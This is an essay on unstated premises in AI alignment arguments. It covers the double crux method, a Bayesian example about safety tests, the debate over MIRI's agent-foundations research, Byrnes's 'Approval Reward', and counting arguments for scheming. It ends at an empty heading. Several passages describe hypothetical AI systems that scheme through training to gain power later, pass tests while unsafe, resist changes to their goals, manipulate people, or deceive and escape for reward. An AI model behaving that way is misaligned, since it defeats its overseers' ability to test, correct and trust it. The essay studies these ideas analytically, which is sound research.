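# Hidden cruxes and unstated assumptions in arguments about AI alignment

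## What a crux is and how an argument can rest on something nobody says

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the aims their builders and users intend, even in situations the builders did not foresee. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, even if nobody notices.

People who study AI alignment disagree widely about how hard it is. Some expect highly capable AI systems to act against human interests by default, perhaps fatally. Others expect ordinary engineering, testing and regulation to keep such systems under control. The two sides can read the same papers, look at the same test results and accept most of each other's stated premises, yet still reach opposite conclusions. One reason is that many arguments about alignment depend on unstated assumptions, and each side supplies its own.

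A premise is a claim that someone offers in support of a conclusion. People often leave premises out in everyday speech. "The restaurant is full of locals, so the food must be good" states one premise and relies on another, that locals choose restaurants for the food. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Most enthymemes are harmless, and stating every premise would make conversation tedious. Problems arise when the listener doesn't share the unstated premise. Someone who thinks the locals come for the cheap beer can agree that the restaurant is full of them and still expect the food to be bad.

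More than one premise could also fill the gap. "Locals always choose for the food" would complete the argument, and so would "locals usually choose for the food", which is easier to defend but supports only a weaker conclusion. A critic who supplies someone else's missing premise therefore partly decides how good the argument looks. The same is true of the argument "the system behaved well in every test, so it is safe to release", which needs some premise linking behaviour in tests to behaviour after release.

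Unstated premises tend to come from a person's background model, the largely unspoken picture of how some part of the world works that they use to interpret evidence and arguments. For example, a driver might ignore a rattle that a mechanic in the passenger seat recognizes as a failing wheel bearing. They have the same evidence, and neither would think to start by explaining how wheels work.

A crux is a belief such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the conclusion in dispute. *Double-Crux*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes there are crocodiles in it and the other believes there are none. Either would switch sides if persuaded about the crocodiles, so the claim that the lake has crocodiles is a double crux, meaning that they disagree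 about it and it is a crux for both of them.

Many premises are not cruxes. If the cautious swimmer also thinks the water is cold enough to kill, then proving that there are no crocodiles in the lake will not persuade them to swim. A crux can also go unstated because both people think it is too obvious to mention.

### The double crux method

"Double crux" is also the name of a conversational method for finding such claims. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills at workshops, developed it, and CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien wrote the first full public account. Suppose two people disagree about claim A, that middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim, B, on which they also disagree. The person who believes A must be ready to give it up if B is false, and the person who rejects A must be ready to accept it if B is true.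 Sabien's example of a possible B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a flat contradiction or a difference in confidence, as when one person thinks something 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific case and prefer questions about actions. "Steve should be more sociable" is hard to settle; "Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday" is easier.
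3. Look for your own cruxes, separately, before the other person's list can influence yours. If asking "why do I believe this?" produces nothing, describe the better world you expect to see if you get your way, and work back from there.
4. Compare lists and look for a shared crux. The two people can also do this aloud, each saying what it would take to make them stop believing their side.
5. Check that the candidate really carries the conclusion. Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about B, states the result as an if-then sentence ("if uniforms do nothing about class distinctions, schools should not require them") and watches for reluctance. Reluctance usually means that some other reason is doing the work.
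6. Repeat, with B as the new disagreement, until the two people reach something they can look up or test.

The second step can end an argument by itself. The later handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst of the 1950s. Kent's team had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he then found that its members had probabilities in mind that ranged from 20% to 80%. According to the handbook, the pair has succeeded once both accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about B, because they now agree on what the answer depends on.

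Eli Tyre, the CFAR instructor who has taught the method most, reduced the search to four questions for a facilitator. Tyre (2020), in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, illustrates them with Barbra, who thinks nobody should drink tea, and Alex, who drinks it all day. The facilitator asks Barbra whether her point is that tea causes cancer, and whether she would be fine with tea if it did not. The facilitator then asks Alex whether he believes that tea causes cancer, and whether he would change his mind if he found out that it did. In the simplest case, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. Tyre admits that real conversations do not go like this. People take many paragraphs to state their point, each question can take a quarter of an hour, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a serious disagreement.

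CFAR lists four preconditions for the method. Both people need the humility to think they might be the one who is wrong. They need to assume good faith, meaning that the other person's beliefs come from real experiences and reasons. They need confidence that a well-defined question has a true answer, even when nobody can find it in practice. And they need some curiosity, if only about what the other person thinks. A person can try the method with somebody who has never heard of it, but then has to supply most of these qualities alone. An invitation to "talk about the underlying reasons for our beliefs" also sounds like a trap to an angry opponent.

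Sabien defends the presumption of good faith by analogy to a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. Someone who always guesses "black" will be right 70% of the time, and sometimes guessing "white" only lowers the score. By the same reasoning, Sabien argues, one should presume good faith of each new opponent unless there is clear evidence against it. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every mistake as equally harmful, and trusting a dishonest opponent may do much more harm than doubting an honest one.

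### Where the method breaks down

Some people will not answer a hypothetical question that contradicts their beliefs. Someone who is sure that vaccines do not cause autism, when asked what they would think if vaccines did, will probably reply that they don't. A reader who commented on Tyre's essay thought that nearly everyone does this with their core beliefs. Tyre agreed that some people cannot answer such questions, and that anyone finds it harder when the conversation is heated or public, since casual listeners can mistake entertaining a claim for endorsing it. Tyre recommends practice, real curiosity about the other view, and attention to what the person is protecting by refusing. In one conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests, Tyre's partner kept avoiding a hypothetical question about whether the movement's strategy would work. They eventually realized that the partner valued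 the protests partly as an expression of pain, which mattered whether or not the strategy succeeded. The question was therefore not about a crux, and by working out why the partner avoided it, they found a premise that neither had stated. Tyre called this an easy case, between two people who trusted each other and knew the method.

A deeper objection concerns people who differ about what counts as evidence. In double crux, a pair moves from claim A to B to C until they reach one they can check. If one of them trusts clinical trials and the other trusts scripture, or a grandmother's experience, they end up disagreeing about how to check a claim, and no further fact will settle that. CFAR mostly answers this through the method's preconditions. The method is for people who already accept that the question has a true answer, and who keep looking for a more concrete claim whenever the current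 one proves unhelpful. Sabien adds that double crux is one tool among several and won't suit some conversations. That is fair, but it limits the method's scope more than it answers the objection. Other readers of the original account conceded that probably no method works for people whose standards differ enough. One of them suggested asking how each person came to trust their standard, since that history may contain ordinary facts on which the two can make progress.

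In a related philosophical dispute, defenders of epistemic uniqueness hold that a given body of evidence allows at most one rational response, and defenders of permissiveness deny this. If permissiveness is right, two jurors who heard the same testimony can reach different verdicts without either being irrational, for instance because they set different standards for what is enough to convict. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, doubts that permissiveness can show both sides to be rational in many philosophical disputes. CFAR's third precondition for double crux does not settle the matter, because two people can agree that a question has one true answer and still disagree, perhaps reasonably, about how far the available evidence points to it.

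If the person who believes A would drop it on learning that B is false, then for that person A implies B. If the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true, then for that person B implies A. Together, these implications make A and B equivalent for the pair. B can still help them decide about A, because the equivalence holds only given their other beliefs, and B may be far easier to investigate. When B isn't easier, the exercise doesn't help. For example, a participant in one of Tyre's sessions had argued about whether advertising is bad on balance, and the resulting double crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are.

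Lewis (2017) makes the most sustained criticism in *Contra double crux*, arguing that on difficult subjects a careful person's view depends on many considerations of moderate weight, so overturning any one of them changes little. If single cruxes are rare, claims that are cruxes for two people at once must be rarer still. Lewis suggests that people instead offer their strongest considerations and discuss them in order of how much each could shift their confidence, without requiring any of them to be decisive or shared. In Lewis's experience, good philosophers already argue this way.

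Lewis also proposed a check that anyone can run at home. If a person would give up A on learning that B is false, that person cannot consistently think A more probable than B:

$$P(A) \le P(B)$$

Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, and names as a crux the claim that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. If the claim is a crux, raising taxes would not be bad without a recession, so they should be at most 60% sure that it is bad. Either their 90% is too high or the recession claim is a strong consideration rather than a crux. Lewis predicted that at least a quarter of the cruxes people name would fail this test, and offered to bet on it.

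A CFAR instructor answered Lewis with an example of a belief that has many independent reasons behind it but still has a crux. Someone may believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and trust in physics. All of those reasons depend on being on Earth, and a person who learned they were on the Moon would drop the figure without finding fault in any textbook. The instructor thought that many stubborn disagreements are similar. The parties accept each other's evidence but disagree about which evidence is relevant, because they take different background assumptions for granted. This seems right and matters for alignment, but it does not show how often a belief depends on a single hidden assumption.

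In a handbook chapter published in 2022, Sabien wrote that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and no controlled trial seems to have appeared since. The existing evidence is informal. In the discussion under Lewis's essay, CFAR staff posted figures from workshop classes in which pairs picked a disagreement and worked on it for about 20 minutes. Of 124 participants, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and the rest rated it at 7.6. Participants reported these results themselves at the end of a class they had chosen to attend, on topics they had picked. Even at face value, the figures suggest that most of the benefit came whether or not the pair found a double crux.

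CFAR staff also described a comparison from a single workshop, where two instructors taught double crux to half the group while a third discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. The instructors judged that the double crux half did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But only that half had been told to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions, and that instruction alone may account for the difference. So there is some evidence that people like the method, weak evidence that it improves conversations, and almost none on whether the claims they find are really cruxes.

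The method also has few users. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, observed in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* (2017) that it had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR. A CFAR staff member who signs as Dan expects it to work best in cases such as two co-founders deciding whether to concentrate on their product, or two housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party. In both cases, the two people will act on the answer, each knows things the other does not, and neither started with a worked-out theory. Alignment researchers who have defended a position in print for years fail at least the last condition. Recent attempts to have language models do part of the work, such as *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), use the idea of a crux without the workshop.

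### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

A small calculation makes the trouble with background models easier to see. Ana and Ben are deciding whether an AI system is safe, and both start at 50%. They watch it go through a test, and it behaves well. Ana thinks that a safe system would behave well in this test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate:

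$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{good behaviour}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.76$$

Ben agrees about safe systems but thinks an unsafe one would behave just as well. For him the second likelihood is also 0.95, so his estimate stays at 50%. Neither he nor Ana has made an error. But if Ana says only that the system passed, and Ben says only that this proves nothing, each will think the other is being obtuse.

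More tests of the same kind widen the disagreement, even though Ana and Ben see the same results. If the system passes a second and a third test, each independent of the others, Ana moves to 91% and then 97%, while Ben stays at 50%.

The crux is the second likelihood, the chance that an unsafe system would pass, which neither of them has stated. Suppose that both would release the system if they were at least 70% confident that it is safe. The formula gives an estimate that high only if the chance of an unsafe system passing is about 0.41 or lower. So their argument over whether the system is safe narrows to whether an unsafe system would pass this test more than about two times in five. This is a double crux, because Ana would no longer release the system if she came to think the chance was higher than that, and Ben would release it if he came to think it wasn't. They could at least investigate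 the question, for example by building deliberately unsafe systems and counting how many pass. Ben might object that a deliberately unsafe system differs from one that became unsafe by accident, and they would then need to look for the crux of that disagreement.

Asking Ben what he would have concluded if the system had failed could have revealed the hidden number earlier. If he believes that safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, a failure should not change his estimate either. Most people in his position would be alarmed by a failure, which means that their likelihoods are not quite equal. If Ben gives an unsafe system a 0.90 chance of passing, a pass raises his confidence that the system is safe only to 51%, but a failure lowers it to 33%. He can then replace the claim that the test proves nothing with a more useful one, that a failure is evidence the system is unsafe but a pass is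 hardly any evidence that it is safe.

Sabien's chapter cites a theorem by Robert Aumann as part of the thinking behind double crux. Two ideal reasoners must end up with the same estimate if they start from the same prior probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The theorem does not apply to Ana and Ben. Although both began at 50%, they would also have to agree beforehand on how probable each observation is if the system is safe and if it is not, and they differed on that from the start.

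Ana's 0.3 and Ben's 0.95 come from pictures of an unsafe system that they may never have put into words. Ana may think of it as a faulty machine whose faults show up when somebody shakes it, while Ben may think of it as a job candidate who can tell when he is being interviewed. In disputes about alignment, such pictures tend to involve three kinds of assumptions. Assumptions about optimisation concern what happens when a training process, or an AI system itself, searches hard for whatever scores best against some goal. Assumptions about generalisation concern how a trained system behaves on inputs and in situations unlike those it was trained on. Assumptions about capabilities concern how far the abilities of AI systems will reach, how soon, and how much power over the world they will bring.

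## Optimisation: is there a simple theory of rational agency behind the pessimism?

Some of the most pessimistic people in the alignment debate have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For years many of its researchers worked on mathematics rather than on existing AI systems. Their agenda, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), is an attempt to work out what good reasoning and good decisions consist of for any agent. Its problems include how an agent should think about actions it does not take, and how confident it should be in a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove or refute.

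Some critics shared MIRI's worry about advanced AI but didn't see why this work should come before research on neural networks, the systems that companies were building. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed an explanation in September 2018. He thought supporters of the agenda tended to share a mindset, which he called "realism about rationality", and that he doubted their research because he doubted the mindset.

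### Momentum or fitness

Ngo compared two scientific concepts. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Biologists can't do the same with evolutionary fitness, although they could hardly work without the concept, because an organism's fitness depends on practically everything about its body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. Ngo listed nine ideas that seem natural to such a person:

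- A simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, or at least human intelligence.
- There is an ideal decision theory, a single correct account of how to choose between actions.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will very likely be an "agent".
- Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data) are foundations of the theory of knowledge.
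- Evidence fixes how confident one should be in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to real people.
- Morality is quite like mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
- It makes sense to ask what humanity would want after an idealised process of reflection, and the answer doesn't depend much on arbitrary details of the process.
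- Contradictory preferences or beliefs are very bad, even when they do no visible harm.

These ideas would make MIRI's agenda look like a very good use of effort. If there is one ideal way to reason and decide, then any system that becomes more intelligent should come closer to it, whoever built the system and by whatever method. Researchers could prove things about the ideal now and expect the results to hold, at least roughly, for machines that do not exist yet. They could also expect optimisation to remove the inconsistencies that keep human beings from pursuing any single goal too hard. For someone who thinks intelligence is like fitness, the ideal agent may be no more useful than the idea of a perfectly fit animal, which is hard to define and would not help anyone understand horses. In a note he added in 2020, Ngo similarly described the core of the dispute as a disagreement about how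 much people can learn about the systems they are worried about from the limiting case of unbounded intelligence.

The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, and that it was fine if some of them contradicted one another. His friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom. The friend added that the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if his brain were made many times larger. Ngo thought that a much smarter mind might remain as oddly modular as a human one. They were now disagreeing about what happens to a mind as it becomes more capable, and they had no much smarter mind to observe.

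Ngo was explaining his position more than defending it, and he did not claim that all nine ideas were false. His main reason for doubt was that all the intelligence observed so far, in animals, humans and neural networks, is messy.

### Whose crux was it?

One participant in the discussion that followed asked how many people recognised their own crux in the essay, and how many thought it described only somebody else's. There were few answers, but they differ in instructive ways.

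Daniel Filan came close to saying he held this belief. He expected a theory of reasoning under limited resources to be about as neat as electromagnetism. If he learned otherwise, he said, he would take more interest in experiments on neural networks, take less interest in the mathematical theory of learning, and expect less from the search for an ideal decision theory. But Filan did not work at MIRI or on its agenda, and he grew uncomfortable when others asked him to defend what he had offered as a description of how he tends to think.

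Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist, defended the mindset as "mostly correct". Kosoy wrote that a fairly simple theory can describe which shapes of continent are possible, even though nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa. Likewise, individual minds might be irregular and still fall under a simple general theory. Ngo answered that an abstract theory of evolution does not help anyone build better birds. Kosoy preferred the comparison with cryptography, where engineers can learn from theory which guarantees they can hope for, though it doesn't supply a finished system.

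Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agenda, wrote in a later review comment on the essay that this was not his crux, that people who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken, and that he saw it as a straw man. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but he didn't think the difference mattered much. Biologists cannot write down an organism's fitness function, yet they consider fitness well worth understanding. Demski suspected that the essay had made the discussion worse by persuading people that they had found the crux.

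Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was sceptical of the agenda, replied that MIRI seemed unusually confident of three things: that people can learn more about ideal rationality, that this knowledge will help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it will arrive in time. He could see how realism about rationality would support all three, and asked what else would. Demski answered that he was also pessimistic about the timing, but worked on the theory because he was even more pessimistic about doing without it. This important unstated premise concerns the prospects of other approaches to alignment and has little to do with whether intelligence resembles momentum.

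Shah then restated the disagreement without the word "realism". He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that the layers have to be reliable. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can forget about the circuits that do the adding, because the answer is practically always right. Programmers can therefore add layer upon layer until they have a search engine, which nobody could explain in terms of circuits alone. Imprecise theories can't support that many layers. A doctor can use the theory of natural selection to predict that overuse of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but that prediction is only a short step from the theory.

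Issa Rice, who collected the debate in a page of notes titled *Something like realism about rationality*, extracted three premises from Shah's comments:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

When an argument's premises are explicit, people in the same camp can reject different ones. In notes, Rice guesses that Demski would reject the claim that the theories will always be imprecise, while two of Demski's senior colleagues, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, would reject the claim that imprecise theories are so hard to build on. Filan also disputed the second claim, pointing out that the founders of the United States built a government on liberalism, which is hardly a precise theory. Shah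 replied that the government was only one level above the theory. Filan then observed that computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because their designers allowed for some failures. Shah accepted that known margins of error would help, but said he would be surprised if a theory of rationality came with margins narrow enough to be useful.

The restatement also did better with Demski, who had rejected the original. Shah asked whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to support layers of abstraction. He guessed that there isn't and that Demski would guess there is, and Demski agreed that this was a crux. Shah had been more hesitant about a closely related claim, that rationality has its own equivalent of the theory of evolution. He first called it a crux but then withdrew the word, because changing his mind about it would shift his views considerably without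 convincing him that MIRI's work was the better investment.

Filan later thought that much of the argument came from ambiguity about what it meant to deny realism. Shah took it to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as exact as the theory of liberalism, while Demski took it to mean that the theory would be about as exact as population genetics, which is a mathematical science. An anti-realist in Demski's sense can therefore still have good reasons to do mathematics.

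### Rice's three worlds

By 2020 it was unclear even what the disagreement was about. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), Rice tried to find out by writing down several cases for HRAD work, each with the objections that would defeat it. Rice called each case a "world". If the debate is in World 1, for example, the World 1 case is what actually motivates MIRI's researchers, and their critics' real objections are to its weak points.

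Rice took the distinction between precise and imprecise theories from Shah's argument. A theory is precise if it supports conclusions two or more levels away from it, and imprecise if it supports them at most one level away. Physics is the usual example of a precise theory, and economics and psychology are examples of imprecise ones. The levels can be layers of abstraction, as in software, or steps in a chain of influence, as when a theory of agents changes how people do machine learning, which in turn changes the AGI they build.

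- In World 1, researchers want to become less confused about reasoning. An imprecise theory is enough, because clearer concepts will help the builders of AGI notice, explain and fix safety problems.
- In World 2, they want a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up. Understanding that agent would also help them predict, roughly, what other AI systems will do.
- In World 3, they want a precise theory that can take any agent, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands, and predict its behaviour.

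Rice found statements by MIRI researchers that fitted World 1 and others that fitted World 2, and mostly doubted that anyone was in World 3. One of the World 1 statements was Demski's: "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". He explained that he worked on the foundations because he was still confused about what people describe with words like "rationality".

Rice then combined the worlds into one formula. The strong case for the agenda, that it should be the overwhelming priority in technical alignment research, holds if

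$$A \land \big(B \lor (C \land D) \lor E\big)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The letters stand for these claims:

- A: research that tries to align machine-learning systems directly is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align AGI.
- C: people can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: they could use a precise theory to help align AGI.
- E: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

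The formula helps explain why Ngo's proposal fitted so few people. Claim C is the part of it closest to realism about rationality, but C settles the matter in only one of the sixteen ways the other four claims could turn out (A and D true, B and E false), whereas A settles it in thirteen of the sixteen ways that B, C, D and E could turn out. These counts are not probabilities, because the combinations are not equally likely, but they fit what Demski told Shah, that he worked on the theory largely because he saw no hope of doing without it.

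The people who replied to Rice did not agree on one world. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought Worlds 1 and 2 sounded about right and that World 3 would be out of reach while AGI was new. He hadn't checked this with his colleagues, whose views differed. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said he was mainly working towards World 3 and expected to get there, though he didn't think the case for the agenda needed it. Kosoy considered World 3 too ambitious because analysing an arbitrary program is almost always intractable.

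David Manheim, who later helped Rice turn the post into a paper, objected to the distinction itself. He argued that every step away from an exact description loses accuracy, and that precise theories are better because people can measure how much accuracy is lost. Economists can do more with a model of perfectly rational consumers, which they know is wrong, than with a more realistic psychological model whose errors they can't measure.

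The dispute had moved a long way by the time Ngo replied. He was enthusiastic about making concepts clearer, which put him in World 1. He objected only to using precise mathematics to seek an imprecise theory, and would have preferred the researchers to draw more on cognitive science. He also admitted that he had criticised the agenda a couple of times and later realised that his criticisms were not cruxes for the people working on it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he has since called the principles of agency "scale-free", which would let evidence from economics and politics inform work on alignment. This is consistent with his 2018 essay, but it shows that many positions are possible between a neat theory of ideal rationality and no general theory at all.

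### Byrnes and the missing reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way brains do, took up a similar question as a pessimist. He expects future AI systems to pursue goals ruthlessly, but he thought that people who expect this should explain why most humans, who are also intelligent and have goals, don't behave that way. He gave his own explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025).

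It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns reward under a rule called the reward function. Byrnes thinks the brain has such a rule, which rewards eating when hungry and punishes pain. He proposes that one part of it, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to how other people feel about us. Someone talking with Zoe feels good when Zoe seems pleased with them and bad when she doesn't. The effect spreads to times when Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think. Byrnes says this is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

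He argues that an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot is seen following the rules, the robot will learn to want something like being seen to follow the rules, and deception can be a good way to achieve that. Approval Reward is different because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans, as though their friends could read their mind.

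On this account, pessimists tacitly picture an AI without anything like Approval Reward, while their opponents picture one that has it because they are thinking of humans or of language models trained to imitate humans. Byrnes gives six examples of intuitions that seem obvious with Approval Reward and strange without it.

1. People think it normal, and often good, for their goals to change over the years. An agent without Approval Reward that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep wanting it until there is a cure, since a change of heart would get in the way.
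2. People distinguish their urges from what they really want. Someone can crave candy and wish they didn't. Byrnes thinks that such wishes come mostly from Approval Reward, and that an agent without it would use reflection mainly to get better at pursuing the desires it already has.
3. People find it natural to be helpful and to defer to others. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate your way of helping, you should try another way. Many pessimists think that corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, does not come naturally to an agent with goals of its own.
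4. People are suspicious of anyone who follows an unconventional plan purely for its distant results. Most long-term plans bring approval straight away, as when someone saving for a car feels proud and tells their friends. People who took highly paid jobs in order to give the money to charity met with disbelief until they had a community that admired them for it. For an agent without Approval Reward, such plans would be ordinary.
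5. People expect norms and institutions to hold up by themselves. Byrnes thinks they do so because about 99% of humans want to follow norms and to punish those who break them, which leaves enough honest judges and police officers to deal with the rest. Among future AGIs he expects the share to be zero.
6. People regard someone who manipulates others like parts of a car engine as a weird anomaly. Pessimists regard this as the default for an agent that gets no reward from anyone's approval.

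Byrnes calls the presence or absence of Approval Reward a "latent uber-crux", because many of the cruxes in the alignment debate seem to him to follow from it. He does not claim that the essay shows alignment is hard. He expects AI systems to learn by reinforcement, and such a system would have Approval Reward only if programmers deliberately wrote it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) still describes writing code that leads to good social motives as an unsolved problem.

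Language models are a different case. They already show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists expect the behaviour to break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes declined to take a side because he did not expect language models to reach AGI. He made that judgement in late 2025, and it has since become harder to defend. If he was wrong, language models may be the case that matters most, and whether their behaviour holds up depends on how training generalises.

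### What readers made of the diagnosis

The forum editor who promoted the essay found it plausible but did not endorse it, and said that such cruxes "can be invisible until someone points them out". Other sympathetic readers doubted that Approval Reward would make an AI system safe. One worried that a system might learn to fool the people whose approval it sought, or tamper with its own sense of what they would approve of. Another reported doing something similar by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character, and becoming noticeably more selfish. A third pointed out that approval motivates only those who care about the approver; people don't choose their lunch to please birds, for example. Byrnes shared many of these concerns.

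An optimistic reader did not accept that the future of AI depends on Approval Reward. This reader expected companies to keep building systems that aren't ruthless, because frightening products are hard to sell, and thought the history of engineering was a better guide than human psychology. Byrnes replied that they probably disagreed mostly because the reader was "expecting LLMs [large language models] forever" and he was not. The reader corrected him, saying that language models might well be replaced, but probably by something no more frightening. Byrnes answered that a dangerous system could be clever enough to look harmless, that people could make money even from a system they knew to be misaligned, and that researchers would build one out of curiosity anyway. By then the discussion was about what kind of system will come next and whether the market would reject a dangerous one, so Approval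 Reward was not the crux for this reader.

In the angriest reply, a reader objected that Byrnes's opening question, what stops humans from being ruthless, assumes that ruthlessness is the natural state of an intelligent mind. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence and are deeply social, so the reader saw no reason to treat the theory as the baseline and the evidence as the anomaly. Byrnes replied that a system capable of difficult feats must find the right actions somehow, either by imitating people or by searching for whatever actions fulfil its desires, and that such a search makes it ruthless unless someone prevents that. He also argued that compassion is separable from social understanding, since about 1% of people are more or less sociopaths and the rest can understand their enemies perfectly well without feeling for them. The reader conceded that experience with language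 models might not carry over to other designs, but maintained that the essay had started from a premise it needed to defend. That criticism seems fair, because Byrnes had set out to expose the unstated assumptions that divide the two camps, and his opening question contained one.

One reader suggested that Approval Reward might not have to be built in. Even a selfish agent can't foresee whose help it will need, so it might do best to behave in ways its community approves of. For example, a traveller might tip a waiter they don't expect to meet again. Byrnes replied that a clever agent would learn why a rule of thumb works and drop it whenever it doesn't, just as he usually, but not always, wears boots in the snow. He conceded more when someone observed that people also differ from ideal agents in seeking satisfaction rather than maximising anything. He agreed that he could write a sequel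 about intuitions unrelated to approval, such as the idea that AI systems will be tools rather than agents.

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, grants that the less human an AI system's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new situation. But he considers this a different worry from the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and he is somewhat reassured by how well current systems already handle unfamiliar inputs. His position fits neither of the pictures Byrnes describes. Someone who holds it could agree that an AI system has no real equivalent of Approval Reward and still be fairly hopeful about the system.

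### When people disown the crux

Unlike Ngo, Byrnes belongs to the camp he describes, but that only makes him an authority on his own assumptions. A commenter on his earlier essay *Foom and doom 2* accused him of "strawmanning" Yudkowsky by claiming that Yudkowsky thinks AI systems can only have goals about the distant future. The commenter said that none of the sources Byrnes had linked supported this. The commenter then attributed a hidden assumption to Byrnes in turn, guessing that he had gone wrong by assuming that corrigibility looks hard only if an AI system's preferences are strictly about the far future.

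An attributed crux is a hypothesis about what would change someone's mind, and that person's denial is evidence against it. Suppose an outsider is 60% confident that some belief is a researcher's crux. The outsider thinks the researcher would deny this 40% of the time if the belief were a crux and 90% of the time if it were not. After a denial, the outsider's confidence should fall to 40%. How far it falls depends on how well the researcher can identify their own cruxes. Background models are largely unspoken, so people can be wrong about which beliefs their conclusions depend on. They may also reject a description because of its wording. "Realism about rationality", for example, combined nine ideas under a name that made them sound naive.

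Outside critics are likely to notice the assumption that would look weakest if stated, and may assume that their opponent relies on the same premise they would need. Ngo's hypothesis did at least imply a checkable prediction, that people who think intelligence is like fitness should see little point in MIRI's agenda. Demski thought rationality was closer to fitness and worked on the agenda anyway, which is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than his calling it a straw man. He also told Shah which beliefs did matter to him, so critics could argue about those instead.

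## Generalisation: what counting arguments assume about training

Ana and Ben disagreed about how often an unsafe AI system would pass a test. How often training produces an unsafe system is a separate question. It is hard to answer because developers can check a system's behaviour on only a tiny share of the inputs it will later receive, and many systems would behave identically on those they check but differently on the rest. Some researchers try to estimate which kind of system training will produce by asking which kind there are more of.

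The best-known argument of this form is about scheming. In Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), a schemer is a system that performs well in training largely because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. Its ultimate goal could be almost anything that extends beyond the current training task, from proving theorems to covering the Moon in solar panels. Schemers with either goal would have the same reason to behave well for now, since their developers might otherwise change the goal or switch them off. The strict version of the argument has four steps:

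1. To earn high reward in training, a system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of goals.
3. In that sense, there are more schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument, more convincing. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He concedes that this is "not especially principled", but he thinks some form of counting underlies most of the other arguments for expecting scheming. In 2023 he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals coherently,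 understands its situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time on long and varied real-world tasks.

A system that isn't a schemer can still be misaligned. One that cares only about its reward for the current task might deceive people, or even try to escape, if that would bring more reward. Systems that behave well for the reasons their developers intend are therefore an even smaller class than non-schemers.

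A counting argument needs a weighting, meaning a probability for each solution that training could arrive at, to conclude that training will probably produce the more numerous kind. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes the general pattern as drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys and therefore expecting an X, absent any strong reason to expect a Y. Somebody who holds one lottery ticket in a million should expect to lose, but only because the draw gives every ticket the same chance. Training is a search that finds some solutions much more easily than others, which could be a strong reason to expect a Y.

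### Four functions, two weightings

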